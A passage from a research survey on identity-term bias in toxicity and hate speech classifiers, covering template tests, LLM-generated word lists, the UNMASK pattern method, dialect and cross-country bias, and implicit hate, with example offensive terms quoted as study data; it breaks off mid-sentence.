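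Language models tested in September 2026 seem much less likely to flag a harmless sentence just because it names a group. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* compares four of them: DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash. The researchers used 421 HateCheck templates that have the same wording for all seven groups, 96 of them harmless. For each group g, they calculated

excess error = average of [error for g − average error for the other six groups]

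over the templates. GLM had wrongly flagged 10.4% of all harmless statements about Black people in HateCheck, but on the identical templates its excess was only 3.6 percentage points. That amounts to three or four extra false positives in 96 sentences, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.2 to 7.8 points. Most other differences in false positives also largely disappeared once the wording was the same. However, these are short artificial sentences, and real comments might give different results.

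The larger effect was in the other direction, with Hy4 and DeepSeek missing more hate against women. The models' explanations suggest why. Hy4 described "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike, but labelled the same sentence about trans people as hate speech. A similar contrast appeared in 22 of the 30 templates that Hy4 got wrong for women. Such explanations do not reliably show how a model reached its answer, so the researchers treat them only as its stated reasons.

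They then added HateCheck's definition of hate speech, which lists sex as a protected characteristic, to the prompt. Hy4's excess of missed hate against women fell only from 8.3 to 6.7 points, a change that could be due to chance. The definition does not list immigrants, and Hy4's excess for them rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points. Leaving a group out of a prompt can therefore do harm, as leaving it off a word list can.

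#### Small models and dedicated safety classifiers

In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) tested models on about 200 items from each of seven safety benchmarks. Half of the items were harmless. One benchmark, ToxiGen, includes harmless statements about minorities. The table shows the results for five small open models and two OpenAI models on all seven.

| Model | Harmless items flagged | Harmful items missed |
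|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.8% | 7.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 40.3% | 10.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 27.2% | 7.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.1% | 26.1% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 9.8% | 54.1% |
| gpt-5.4-mini | 9.7% | 19.4% |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 5.7% | 24.9% |

Llama and Mistral flagged a sentence in which someone describes coming out to their parents as hard but freeing. Gemma correctly did not. The identity term may have triggered the flags, but Llama flagged most harmless items of any kind, and Hu does not report error rates by group. Measuring the term's effect would require testing the same sentences with and without it.

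Hu also tested four dedicated safety classifiers: Llama Guard 3, WildGuard, ShieldGemma and Aegis. All four flagged harmless items less often than the average general-purpose model, which flagged 32.9% of them. But ShieldGemma missed 50.2% of harmful items and Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5%, so they may flag fewer harmless items partly because they flag less overall.

Specialised training does not seem to help much with reclaimed slurs. Chance and Chang found no consistent difference between general-purpose systems and dedicated moderation systems. Llama 3 and Llama Guard 3 differed by only 0.01 in F1, and GPT-4o did slightly better than OpenAI's moderation model. Both types of system did best on "bitch" and worst on the N-word.

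Some filters used to prepare training data for language models still work by matching words. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) audits several, including a blocklist that removes any text containing a word from its list of sexual terms. Earlier research cited in the paper found that such blocklists also remove harmless uses of identity terms, which would leave fewer of these uses in the training data.

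## Letting a language model propose the terms

Salience and entropy can only rank words that occur in the texts a researcher runs through the classifier. A language model has learned from far more text, so it can suggest plurals, synonyms and even groups that the dataset barely mentions. Before language models could write usable lists, researchers used the simpler method of choosing a few seed words and using outside text to find related ones.

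### Growing a list from seed words

A word embedding turns each word into a list of numbers, so that words with similar uses get similar numbers. Liang, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Understanding and Mitigating Social Biases in Language Models*, took a public set of embeddings called GloVe and ten pairs of seed words, such as "he" and "she". For religion they used six triples, such as "rabbi", "priest" and "imam". They subtracted the average of each pair or triple from its members, which leaves mostly what sets the members apart, and calculated the main directions b₁ to bₖ in which these differences run. Any other word w then gets the score

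projection(w) = Σ bᵢ · e(w), summed over the k directions

where e(w) is the word's embedding. A high score means that the word goes with one group much more than with the others. The researchers kept the 500 highest-scoring words.

They wanted to make text generation fairer, not to detect toxicity, so their method uses no toxicity labels. They also call the listed words "bias-sensitive", but they mean words at risk of undesirable associations with a group. They corrected the predictions of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, more strongly when many of the most likely next words were on the list.

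For men the list included "captain" and "football", and for women "pregnant" and "socialite". The words for Muslims included "sunni" and "pakistani", many first names such as "khalid", and "terrorists". Five annotators reviewed the top 100 words for each group and judged 32% of those for Islam severely negative. So the method returns stereotypes along with identity terms, as well as noise such as "vesicle" for Jews and "scrappage" for Christians. GPT-2's own embeddings gave worse results, with "the" and "of" among the top words for men and "protein" among those for Muslims.

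### Word lists written by a language model

In *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (December 2025), Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues asked a language model for the words directly. Their pipeline checks text datasets for stereotypes and for groups that the text mentions too rarely, and it needs a word list for each group. They found existing lists inadequate. Most cover gender, and a commonly used list for religion has only Judaism, Christianity and Islam. Some lists count "nurse" as a word for women or include animal pairs such as "cow" and "bull". They found no extensive list for age.

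They set six criteria for a good word:

| A word must be | Example of what this excludes |
|---|---|
| a label for a group or its members | "cow" for women |
| linguistically correct | misspellings |
| unambiguous | "parent" for middle-aged people |
| free of associations | "European" for Christians |
| simple, not a compound | "male developer" |
| not a proper name | "Jordan" |

The prompt contained a version of these rules and some examples. The researchers ran it 15 times for each group, asking for 300 words per run, and merged the results. They used further prompts to add plurals and counterparts, such as "groom" for "bride". They then removed words that never occurred in a large collection of texts, and one researcher checked the leading candidates by hand.

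To evaluate the method, Görge and colleagues compared its gender words with a published list, of which 171 pairs met their criteria. Llama 3.3 70B produced about 53% of these words. GPT-4.1 produced 80% of the female words and 84% of the male ones, but it made more than 1,100 suggestions for each gender. The researchers kept only the most frequent suggestions, which left 324 pairs, and the human check reduced these to 142. The final list contained only 56% of the published words. The researchers point out that the new words on their list are more frequent in their data than the published words it lacks.

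They had no comparable list for religion or age. The most frequent suggestions for religion were vague, such as "community" for Christianity, so they instead checked the first 100 words the model produced. They kept 75 for Islam but only 18 for Buddhism. For age, they kept 83 words for young people and 19 for middle-aged people. The criteria were also hard to apply consistently. The reviewer rejected "monk" as ambiguous, although the prompt had given it as a good example of a word for Buddhists.

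The criteria suit the researchers' purpose of counting how often a text mentions each group, but they suit toxicity data less well. Requiring correct spelling excludes the misspellings that Klu and Sethi deliberately added to their list, and requiring each term to be a label for people excludes "mosques", which Kennedy's classifier relied on heavily. The method also uses no toxicity labels or toxicity classifier, so a researcher still has to find out which of the identity terms it produces are bias-sensitive.

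### From 1,695 suggestions to ten patterns

UNMASK, which Ravuru and Srivastava presented in August 2026, adds those checks. A language model suggests patterns, a statistical test selects the ones associated with a label, and edited texts show whether a trained classifier relies on them.

The researchers took 5,000 comments from the Civil Comments training data, balanced between toxic and harmless. They showed the comments to GPT-4o in batches of 40, without the labels, and asked for surface patterns that recur but are not essential to the task. For each pattern, GPT-4o wrote a description and a line of Python code that returns true or false for any text. For film reviews, one test returns true if the review contains "superb", "excellent" or "wonderful". A test can also count words or measure length. Because each test is code, it gives the same answer every time and takes very little computation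 to run on a whole dataset.

Withholding the labels prevents GPT-4o from using them to find which words are common in toxic comments. But the prompt defines the task, and GPT-4o's training text probably included research on identity terms in toxicity datasets, perhaps including this one. Some of its suggestions may therefore come from its training text rather than from the data it was given.

| Step | Patterns left |
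|---|---|
| GPT-4o suggests patterns | 1,695 |
| Merge identical and similarly described patterns | 506 |
| Check and repair the code | 418 |
| Merge similar patterns that match largely the same comments | 223 |
| Test the association with a label and keep the best | 10 |

A second language model, Qwen3-32B, checked whether each line of code matched its description, and GPT-4o rewrote the code that didn't.

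The statistical step used 70% of the comments, with the other 30% held back. Suppose that half of 3,500 comments are toxic, and a pattern matches 100 of them, 70 of which are toxic. The odds ratio compares the odds of toxicity with and without the pattern:

(70/30) / (1,680/1,720) ≈ 2.4

Fisher's exact test calculates how likely such an uneven split would be if the pattern and the label were unrelated. Here that probability, the p-value, is below 1 in 10,000. The test counts the possible splits exactly, so it also works for patterns that match only a few comments. Another advantage of the odds ratio over PMI is that balancing the sample between toxic and harmless comments does not systematically change it.

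With 223 patterns, about 11 would pass at the usual 5% level by luck alone. To prevent this, the researchers sorted the p-values from smallest to largest and accepted every result up to the last rank i at which

pᵢ ≤ (i/m) × 0.05

where m is the number of tests. This procedure, named after Benjamini and Hochberg, keeps the expected share of false discoveries among the accepted results to about 5%. A pattern also had to pass again on the held-back comments, with an odds ratio of at least 1.5 both times.

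Finally, the researchers ranked the surviving patterns by odds ratio, recall (the share of comments with the label that a pattern matched) and precision (the share of matched comments that had the label). They merged patterns that usually occurred together and kept the top ten. They do not report how many patterns had passed the earlier tests.

### Editing comments to see what the classifier uses

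An association in the data does not show that a classifier uses the pattern, so Ravuru and Srivastava trained BERT and RoBERTa (a model of the same design pre-trained on more text) and first compared false positive rates. If a classifier relies on a pattern, it should flag harmless comments with the pattern more often than those without it. All ten patterns passed this check. The paper does not give the rates, though they would be the study's most direct measure of over-flagging.

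A higher rate could still have another cause. Comments that mention race, for example, may also be angrier. So GPT-4o rewrote comments to remove a pattern while changing as little else as possible and keeping the label the same. The code confirmed that the pattern had gone, and Qwen3-32B judged the label without knowing what it was supposed to be. For each accepted edit, the researchers calculated

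Δp = p(toxic | edited comment) − p(toxic | original comment)

A classifier was judged to use a pattern if editing the texts lowered the probability by more than three percentage points on average and a significance test showed that the drop was unlikely to be due to chance. Researchers call such edited texts counterfactuals. Unlike deleting a word, these edits give the classifier normal text.

The table shows the average change in percentage points. The third column lists which of the eight identity attributes used in the *WILDS* version of Civil Comments share a word with the pattern.

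| Pattern | BERT | Identity attributes | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| religious keywords | −43.0 | Christian, Muslim, other religions | −42.6 |
| racial or ethnic identifiers | −48.5 | Black, White | −47.8 |
| ethnic, religious or racial group names | −52.1 | Black, White, Christian, Muslim | −51.0 |
| race or ethnicity mentions | −46.3 | Black, White | −45.2 |
| terms about racism or supremacy | −49.5 | Black, White | −49.2 |
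| sexual orientation terms | −49.4 | LGBTQ | −47.6 |
| social issues (racism, sexism) | −48.3 | none | −48.4 |
| frequent use of "you" | −39.7 | none | −40.1 |
| interjections | −24.3 | none | −28.4 |
| derogatory terms ("idiot", "stupid") | −66.8 | none | −65.6 |

Six of the ten patterns contain words for the benchmark's identities, covering six of the eight. The pattern for social issues is related to gender but contains no identity term. The last three have no counterpart among the attributes. Several patterns still overlap heavily after merging, and five of the ten concern race.

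#### The stricter test

These effects are probably overestimated, because GPT-4o usually removed every pattern in a comment at once. In an invented comment such as "Muslims are idiots", it would have to replace both "Muslims" and "idiots", and the fall in the score would count towards both religious keywords and derogatory terms. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that the figures are upper limits on each pattern's effect.

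They also ran a stricter test, in which GPT-4o removed one pattern and left the others in place. On BERT, nine patterns passed but interjections failed, with a p-value of 0.068, so interjections may affect the classifier only in combination with other patterns. The paper does not give the size of these effects, so it is unclear how much of the 43 points for religious keywords comes from religion.

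#### Are the patterns spurious?

The prompt asked GPT-4o for patterns that are not essential to the task, but it suggested "idiot" and "stupid", which are real signs of abuse. Like importance scores, the edits can't show which patterns a classifier should ignore.

Ravuru and Srivastava's control experiment raises the same problem. On two datasets of film reviews, UNMASK found words such as "superb" and "terrible", but removing them changed the predictions by less than one point on average. The researchers had expected this, because sentiment words express what the classifier is supposed to detect. But insults also express what a toxicity classifier is supposed to detect, and removing them had the largest effect.

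To check the quality of the edits, a reviewer read 50 of the edited Civil Comments, five for each pattern, and found that 49 had kept their label. This is reassuring, but an edit can turn a vicious comment into a merely rude one without changing its label, and a good classifier should then give it a lower score.

### Worst-group accuracy

Ravuru and Srivastava then used the patterns to correct the classifiers, and judged the result by worst-group accuracy. This is the lowest accuracy among the *WILDS* benchmark's 16 groups, one for each combination of identity and label:

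WGA = min accuracy(a, y), over all identities a and labels y

Here accuracy(a, y) is the share of correct predictions among comments that mention identity a and have label y. A comment that mentions two identities counts in both groups. A score of 70% means the classifier wrongly flags at most 30% of the harmless comments that mention any given identity and misses at most 30% of the toxic ones.

The correction comes from *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022). This method keeps the trained classifier's internal representation of each text and retrains only the last layer, as a logistic regression, on balanced groups. Someone normally has to label the groups by hand, but Ravuru and Srivastava used their code to sort the training comments. For each pattern, they took equal numbers of toxic and harmless comments, both with and without the pattern.

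To find out whether the patterns were worth the effort, they applied the same correction to BERT using groups from simpler methods. The table gives averages over three training runs, except for the hand-labelled result, which comes from the 2022 paper.

| Source of the groups | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| no correction | 59.0% | 92.6% |
| ten words with the highest PMI | 64.8% | 90.4% |
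| PMI words that passed the statistical tests | 68.2% | 90.5% |
| language model's suggestions, untested | 65.1% | 89.7% |
| UNMASK, nine patterns | 71.8% | 91.0% |
| hand-labelled identities | 70.1% | not reported |

RoBERTa rose from 55.7% to 72.1% with all ten patterns, so the patterns did about as well as hand-labelled identities. BERT's score varied by about two points between runs, so the results don't show that the patterns did better or that dropping the interjections helped. BERT reached 70.7% with all ten patterns, which is within that variation.

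#### What the improvement measures

The uncorrected BERT model did worst on toxic comments that mention Christians, missing about 41% of them. Its low worst-group accuracy therefore came from missing abuse rather than from flagging harmless comments. This doesn't fit well with the interpretation in *Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization*, which takes good worst-group accuracy as a sign that a classifier does not treat identities as evidence of toxicity.

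Much of the improvement may therefore have little to do with identity. The ten PMI words were all insults, yet using them still raised the score by almost six points. This is likely because every version of the correction retrains the last layer on equal numbers of toxic and harmless comments, while toxic comments are a small minority in the full data. That balance alone should make a classifier catch more abuse. The paper doesn't report a control that retrains on a balanced sample without any patterns, which would show how much of the gain comes from balancing.

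Another correction gives clearer evidence about identity. Much as Zhou's team did with word counts, the researchers trained BERT together with a simple model whose only input was which patterns a comment contained. Worst-group accuracy was 66.0% with UNMASK's patterns, below the 69.3% with PMI words. But compared with the average of the three simpler methods, UNMASK's patterns made BERT more accurate on harmless comments about each of the eight identities, by up to 6.1 points, and less accurate on toxic comments about each, by up to 5.9 points. So the patterns reduced false positives, which worst-group accuracy alone would not have shown, but also made BERT miss more abuse.

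### What the language model can miss

None of UNMASK's ten patterns contains a word for men or women. The paper does not explain why, but words like "she" may be so common in harmless comments that their odds ratio stays below 1.5. No pattern covers disability either, and the benchmark has no disability group, so results on it cannot reveal this gap.

The small sample makes rare groups hard to find. The 5,000 comments are about 2% of the training data. If transgender people appear in them as often as in Jigsaw's annotated comments, only about 28 comments mention them, including about eight in the set held back for the second test. A pattern about transgender people would pass that test only if nearly all eight were toxic. GPT-4o might not propose the pattern at all, because its prompt specifies patterns that recur within a batch of 40 comments, and only about one batch in five would contain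 any comment mentioning transgender people. GPT-4o could still include them in a broader pattern, such as "sexual orientation terms", but that depends on what it already associates with the category.

Using a different model is one way to look for blind spots. The researchers repeated the search with gpt-oss-120b, an open model, on a dataset of sentence pairs. Its suggestions included nine of GPT-4o's ten final patterns, and the search cost about three dollars. The agreement suggests the results don't depend on GPT-4o alone, though two models can overlook the same thing. Nobody has yet reported this comparison for toxic comments, though it would be cheap to run with several current models.

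Some shortcuts can't be written as a line of code. Ravuru and Srivastava give topic and style as examples. A classifier might rely on the general tone of a comment, and no test for particular words or lengths would detect that.

A pattern such as "religious keywords" also doesn't specify which words are bias-sensitive. The code behind it presumably contains a word list, but the paper includes the code only for its other datasets, so readers can't tell whether the pattern covers five words or fifty. The effect of −43 points is an average over all of these words, so one word, such as "Muslim", might account for most of it, as with Ebert's average for identity terms. To get a usable word list, a researcher would have to extract the words from the code and repeat the edits for each word separately.

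## What a list of single words misses

A word list has one entry for each word, no matter who writes it, where or when. This causes errors even if researchers choose and test every entry carefully. They can fix some by recalculating the list for a particular dialect, country or year. Others remain because whether a text is abusive often doesn't depend on any single word.

### Swear words in African American English

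In 2019, Perspective gave "I saw his ass yesterday" a toxicity score of 95% and "I saw him yesterday" a score of 6%. The two sentences mean the same thing, but the first is in African American English, a dialect many Black Americans speak. Sap, Card and colleagues used this example in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019) to introduce a study of two Twitter datasets, Davidson's and Founta's. They estimated each tweet's dialect from its words, with the kind of census-based model that Mozafari's team later used.

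A classifier trained on Davidson's tweets wrongly labelled 46.3% of the inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, but only 9.0% of those in white-aligned English. Overall accuracy would have hidden this gap, since the classifier was more accurate on African American English (94.3%) than on white-aligned English (87.5%), probably because annotators had labelled most of the African American English tweets offensive. For a classifier trained on Founta's data, the rates of wrongly predicted abuse were 26.0% for African American English and 4.5% for white-aligned English.

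The labels may be biased too. Sap and colleagues asked people to rate 1,351 tweets and told some of them each tweet's likely dialect. When people had this information, the average rating of whether a tweet in African American English could offend anyone fell from 0.55 to 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 1. PMI, LMI and skewed occurrence are all calculated from the labels without correcting them, so they would count "ass" as a sign of abuse partly because annotators had misread it.

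Other datasets and newer tests show the same bias. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) found it in classifiers trained on each of five Twitter datasets. *How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) reports that toxic-bert, a widely used open classifier, scored African American English as 1.8 times more toxic on average than standard American English.

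#### Separating swear words from grammar

In *Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, Harris, Halevy and colleagues (2022) tried to find out which features of African American English lead classifiers to flag tweets. They trained one BERT classifier on Davidson's tweets and another on Founta's, then ran both on 50,000 tweets that were very likely to be in the dialect. In about 6,000 tweets with swear words, they replaced each swear word with a milder word of similar meaning. In one case, the Davidson classifier labelled a tweet as offensive when it said a stranger "knew about her ass", but as normal when "ass" was changed to "butt".

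| Tweets in African American English | Davidson classifier: offensive | Davidson classifier: hate | Founta classifier: abusive | Founta classifier: hate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all 50,000 | 28.5% | 0.9% | 19.9% | 5.4% |
| about 6,000 with swear words | 96.2% | 2.5% | 67.8% | 27.9% |
| the same tweets, swear words replaced | 64.1% | 1.9% | 51.0% | 5.5% |

Replacing the swear words lowered the combined share of tweets flagged with either label by 33 percentage points for one classifier and 39 for the other. Swear words explain much of the flagging, but both classifiers still flagged the edited tweets more than twice as often as the full set of tweets. One reason may be that the replacement was imperfect, since only 78% of 50 edited tweets checked had lost every swear word and kept their meaning. The study also has no tweets in white-aligned English for comparison, so it can't show how much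 of the gap between the dialects comes from swearing.

Grammar seemed to matter much less. Harris and colleagues looked for four kinds of construction, including "finna" (about to), the habitual "be" in "he be working out", and multiple negatives. For each construction, the Davidson classifier labelled 25% to 29% of the tweets containing it in the full set as offensive, about the same as for all tweets. However, this compares tweets only with others in the same dialect. A fairer test, which the researchers leave for future work, would compare each sentence with its equivalent in standard English.

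A word list could help if swear words cause so much of the flagging, but most of the lists described so far would leave them out, either because they contain only names for groups or because their makers treat swear words as real signs of abuse. A standard list of swear words is not enough either. The list Harris and colleagues started with lacked many swear words common in African American English, so they had to add many words from the tweets.

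Researchers can partly fix the count-based methods by scoring words separately for each dialect, using labels from people who speak it. "Ass" could then count as bias-sensitive in one dialect and as a sign of abuse in another, which isn't possible with a single list for all English. Mozafari's dialect test doesn't require choosing words, but it also doesn't show which words cause the difference.

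### Terms from seven countries

In *Detecting Cross-Geographic Biases in Toxicity Modeling on Social Media*, Ghosh, Jurgens and colleagues (2021) tried to find bias-sensitive words without starting from a list of groups. In their examples, Perspective scored "You are a Tamilian!" at 0.74 and "You are a Californian!" at 0.17. It scored a sentence with a common Hindi insult at only 0.10, but the same sentence with the English equivalent at 0.97. They collected 73 million tweets from India, Pakistan, Nigeria, Ghana, Jamaica, Mexico and the Philippines, and used Perspective's own scores instead of human labels to decide which tweets counted as toxic.

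#### Finding local words

The first phase has two filters. Within each country, the researchers compared how often a word occurs in toxic and in other tweets:

z = (log-odds in toxic tweets − log-odds in other tweets) / standard error

They adjusted the counts using the word's expected frequency, so that a word seen only twice could not get an extreme score. This filter alone would mostly return swear words common everywhere. The second filter therefore compares countries, using the same number of toxic tweets from each. For example, it keeps a word for India only if the word is significantly more common in toxic tweets from India than in the mixed collection.

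This left lists ranging from 260 words for Jamaica to 666 for India. India's list included "muslims", "journo" and "presstitutes", a slur for journalists. Pakistan's included "feminists" and "israeli", and Nigeria's included "africa" and "virgin".

#### Sorting them with templates

A word can be common in toxic tweets without affecting the classifier, so the second phase tested the nouns and names in 33 template sentences. With "person" in the slot, these sentences scored from 0.05 ("The person is there") to 0.89 ("Person sucks"). The researchers replaced "person" with each term and recorded all 33 scores. A clustering algorithm grouped terms that had similar effects on the scores, producing four groups. The table shows the groups for India.

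| Effect on the scores | Examples | What the group mostly contains |
|---|---|---|
| largest rise in the middle of the range | "muslim", "feminist", "indian", "women" | harmless words that the classifier penalises |
| almost every sentence scores high | "morons", "scum", "imbecile" | insults that it recognises |
| low scores rise, high scores barely change | "terrorist", "thug", "presstitute" | insults that it recognises only weakly |
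| little change | "journalist", "country", "congi" | harmless words and insults that it does not know |

Looking at a word's scores across all the templates is better than averaging them, because "Muslim" and a mild insult could raise the average score by the same amount but in different sentences.

To check the groups, Ghosh and colleagues recruited 25 raters in each country except Jamaica, where they found none, and collected five ratings for each of 250 words per country. Indian raters found the first group of words no more offensive than the last, which supports the idea that Perspective wrongly penalised the first group. Nigerian raters, however, found the first group, which included "feminist" and "africans" but also "junkie" and "maggot", more offensive than the last.

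The templates also cannot separate insults from harmless words in the last group. "Congi", a slur for supporters of India's Congress Party, affects the toxicity score as little as "country" does, so only someone who knows the word can tell that the classifier is missing an insult. The first phase will find an unknown insult only if people often use it in tweets that Perspective scores as toxic for some other reason.

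Correcting the classifier was harder than finding the words. Ghosh and colleagues trained DistilBERT on Civil Comments and studied 120 words that their method returned. Replacing all of them with a placeholder lowered F1 from 0.70 to 0.63 and the average BPSN AUC from 0.88 to 0.86, so false positives probably got slightly worse. Ramponi and Tonelli had more success with masking, perhaps because they masked harmless identity words separately. The 120 words included insults, which the classifier needs. Ghosh and colleagues suspect that DistilBERT had already learned some of the bias before they trained it on the comments.

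Researchers can recalculate PMI, LMI and skewed counts for each country if they have enough labelled comments from that country. They don't need labels to run the template test on local terms. Adapting a hand-written list takes more work, because people from each country have to supply the missing terms.

### The same list in eleven languages

Translating a list introduces further errors. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, tested HurtLex, a list of offensive words in more than fifty languages, translated largely from an Italian one. They flagged every test sentence in HateCheck, and in its versions in ten other languages, that contained a listed word.

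In English, the list flagged 52.7% of harmless sentences that resemble hate speech, such as ones that quote it in order to object. It flagged 4.3% in Arabic and none in Hindi. The Hindi test sentences were in Latin letters, as many people write Hindi online, but the list has Hindi words only in Devanagari script, so it matched nothing and missed all the hateful sentences too.

Adding common Latin spellings would fix that error, but a longer list does not necessarily separate harmful from harmless sentences better. When Sabadin and colleagues put very common words back into the English list, it missed 45.7% of hateful sentences that contain no slurs or insults, down from 60.7%, but flagged 70.2% of the harmless ones.

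### Words that gain a new meaning

"Snowflake" can mean a crystal of snow or, as an insult, someone who takes offence too easily. In *HALTT*, Franzese, Benamara and colleagues (2026) collected words like this, which have gained an offensive meaning but kept a harmless one. They started with 21,263 entries from nine lists of abusive words and looked up their meanings in Wiktionary. They kept words that had at least one offensive and one neutral meaning and that occurred in both American newspapers from 1770 to 1964 and online posts from 2001 to 2024. These and other filters left 2,503 words.

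A small language model then read each word's definitions without seeing the word itself, so that it could not rely on the word's present reputation. It judged that 522 words had both an offensive and an inoffensive meaning. Finally, two versions of Google's Gemini 3 judged these words twice, once in the role of an early 20th-century linguist and once as a modern one. The researchers wanted words that the models considered hateful in only one of the two roles.

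Two runs of the same model shared only about 20% of the words they returned, and runs of different models shared about 5%. The researchers therefore ran each model ten times, combined its answers and kept the 23 words that both models had returned at least once. After reading examples, they removed four and published the other 19, among them "karen", "curry", "tart", "ratchet" and "shill".

As a check, the researchers chose five words in advance that the process should find, and it found all five. But the prompt for the historical role listed one of them, "snowflake", as an example of an inoffensive word, along with "retarded", which is also on the final list. The models therefore had help with at least two of the 19 words.

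All 19 words became more offensive. Franzese and colleagues attribute this to their sources, since old newspapers rarely printed abuse, while the modern posts include some from extremist forums. The starting lists probably contributed too, because a word that was an insult in 1900 but is harmless now is unlikely to be on a modern list of abusive words.

#### Politicians' names in fake news

A word can also become misleading without changing its meaning. *Mitigation of Diachronic Bias in Fake News Detection Dataset* (Murayama, Wakamiya and Aramaki, 2021) used LMI to find two-word phrases associated with fake news. In headlines from 2007 to 2015, "barack obama" ranked second. In posts about COVID-19, "donald trump" ranked second and "bill gates" fifth. The high PMI of "trump" in the tweets Ramponi and Tonelli studied shows that toxicity datasets have similar problems.

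The researchers replaced each person's name with the office they held, so both Obama and Trump became "President of the United States". They trained BERT on the older headlines and tested it on the COVID-19 posts.

| Change to the texts | Accuracy on COVID-19 posts |
|---|---|
| none | 53.0% |
| names of people, places and organisations deleted | 66.4% |
| names replaced with a general label such as "person" | 68.0% |
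| people's names replaced with their office or occupation | 68.9% |

Hiding the names produced most of the gain, and specifying the office added little. The improvement was much smaller in the other direction, from 54.2% to 55.6% when BERT was trained on the COVID-19 posts. The two datasets differ in topic and format as well as date, so time is not the only possible reason for the errors.

#### What yearly scores can fix

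*Evolving Hate Speech Online* (2025) warns that as fixed lists of hateful words age, they miss new slurs and flag words that are no longer hateful. *Hatevolution* (2025) proposes testing language models on hate speech from different years to see whether their F1 scores stay high and stable.

Researchers can calculate PMI or LMI separately for each year to see when a politician's name or a new insult becomes associated with toxicity, but this requires newly labelled comments every year. They could repeat Ghosh's first phase with unlabelled comments, though a classifier that wasn't trained on a new insult may not label any tweets containing it as toxic, and the method would then miss the insult. Skewed prediction requires retraining the classifier, since an old one will keep giving "karen" the same score.

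A yearly score can't separate two meanings of a word that are both in use that year. If half the comments containing "snowflake" are about the weather, the word gets one middling score that fits neither use. Template tests are more useful than counts here. A researcher could write harmless sentences about snow, curry and pastry tarts and check whether the classifier flags them, as Franzese and colleagues suggest.

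### Abuse without an abusive word

The sentence "Women fabricate menopausal symptoms" contains no slur or swear word. *On the Interaction of Identity Hate Classification and Data Bias* (Parent, Georgiades and colleagues, 2025) quotes it from a dataset of implicit hate, meaning hate that attacks a group through stereotypes or other indirect claims. The dataset's creators searched Twitter for sentences in which gay people, Jews, Muslims or women are the subject of a negative verb. Annotators judged 57% of the results hateful.

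A word list is little use on this dataset. Every tweet, hateful or not, mentions one of the four groups, so a group name cannot distinguish hateful tweets from the others. Adding "fabricate" to a list of abusive words would catch the example, but it would also flag reports about companies that fabricate steel.

Parent and colleagues tested whether a classifier could learn more general signs of implicit hate from these tweets. They trained three simple classifiers and tested them on a second set of tweets with more varied sentence structures.

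| Classifier | F1, same dataset | F1, more varied tweets | F1, more varied tweets, with some added to training |
|---|---|---|---|
| support vector machine | 74.3 | 53.2 | 64.5 |
| random forest | 70.6 | 51.3 | 71.2 |
| naive Bayes | 73.6 | 58.6 | 71.4 |

The classifiers lost between 15 and 21 points on the new tweets, only partly because those tweets attacked other groups. When the researchers counted only hate against the original four groups, F1 was still between 52 and 65. They conclude that searching for one sentence pattern had biased the dataset. That is likely, but the two sets also came from different searches and annotators, and adding varied tweets to the training data would help with those differences too. The researchers avoided large language models, whose training data might have included the test tweets, so they did not measure how well those models generalise.

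A method like UNMASK could propose a pattern such as "a group name followed by a negative verb", which no single word can express. But a classifier trained on examples of that pattern may still miss implicit hate phrased differently.

#### Newer moderation models

Sabadin and colleagues compared their word list with four trained models. Three of the models were released in 2025 to check whether text is safe. The table shows the results for the list and the two largest models. The hateful sentences contain no slurs, swear words or direct insults.

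| Language and error | Word list | Qwen3Guard 8B | PolyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| English: harmless flagged | 52.7% | 26.2% | 60.7% |
| English: implicit hate missed | 60.7% | 8.6% | 0.7% |
| German: harmless flagged | 30.6% | 31.0% | 65.4% |
| German: implicit hate missed | 83.4% | 15.9% | 5.5% |
| Arabic: harmless flagged | 4.3% | 28.7% | 69.0% |
| Arabic: implicit hate missed | 100% | 63.4% | 15.9% |
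| Hindi in Latin letters: harmless flagged | 0% | 19.9% | 56.7% |
| Hindi in Latin letters: implicit hate missed | 100% | 77.1% | 40.0% |

In English, the word list flagged harmless sentences more often (52.7%) than implicitly hateful ones (39.3%). Most of the hateful sentences it flagged contained identity terms such as "gay" and "black", which also caused many of the false alarms. Removing these terms would reduce both the false alarms and the number of hateful sentences caught.

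The larger models did much better in nine of the eleven languages. Their average AUC for ranking implicit hate above harmless sentences was 0.81 in those languages, compared with 0.65 for a smaller version of Qwen3Guard. But in Arabic and Hindi, the larger models' average AUC was between 0.54 and 0.59, close to chance.

Because all five systems nearly always did worse than native speakers, the paper concludes that they still judge text largely by its wording rather than by what it does. The results support the comparison better than this explanation, since a model can misjudge a sentence for reasons other than its vocabulary. The three safety models were also built to check chatbot requests, not to moderate hate speech. All three authors have ties to a company that develops systems for detecting harmful behaviour, which gives them an interest in the conclusion.

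They also repeat a claim from the abstract of Sap and colleagues' paper that classifiers were up to twice as likely to label tweets by self-identified African Americans as offensive. The results in that paper show a factor of about two for tweets in African American English, but only 1.5 for tweets by African American authors.

### The same words from a different speaker

Some messages are harmful or harmless depending on who sends them. Sabadin and colleagues give the example "don't tell your mum about our chats", which may be part of grooming if an unknown adult sends it to a 13-year-old, or may be about a surprise present if an older sibling sends it. Word scores can't distinguish the two cases because the messages are identical. The researchers know of no public dataset with such pairs, so nobody can yet measure how often moderation systems get them wrong.

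Reclaimed slurs raise the same problem, and here some measurements exist. For *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, members of the targeted communities read 100 posts for each of three slurs. They said whether they would want a moderation system to report each post, first supposing that the author belonged to the group and then that the author did not. The researchers compared the share who said yes with Perspective's score for attacks on identity:

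difference = average of |share who would report the post − Perspective's score|

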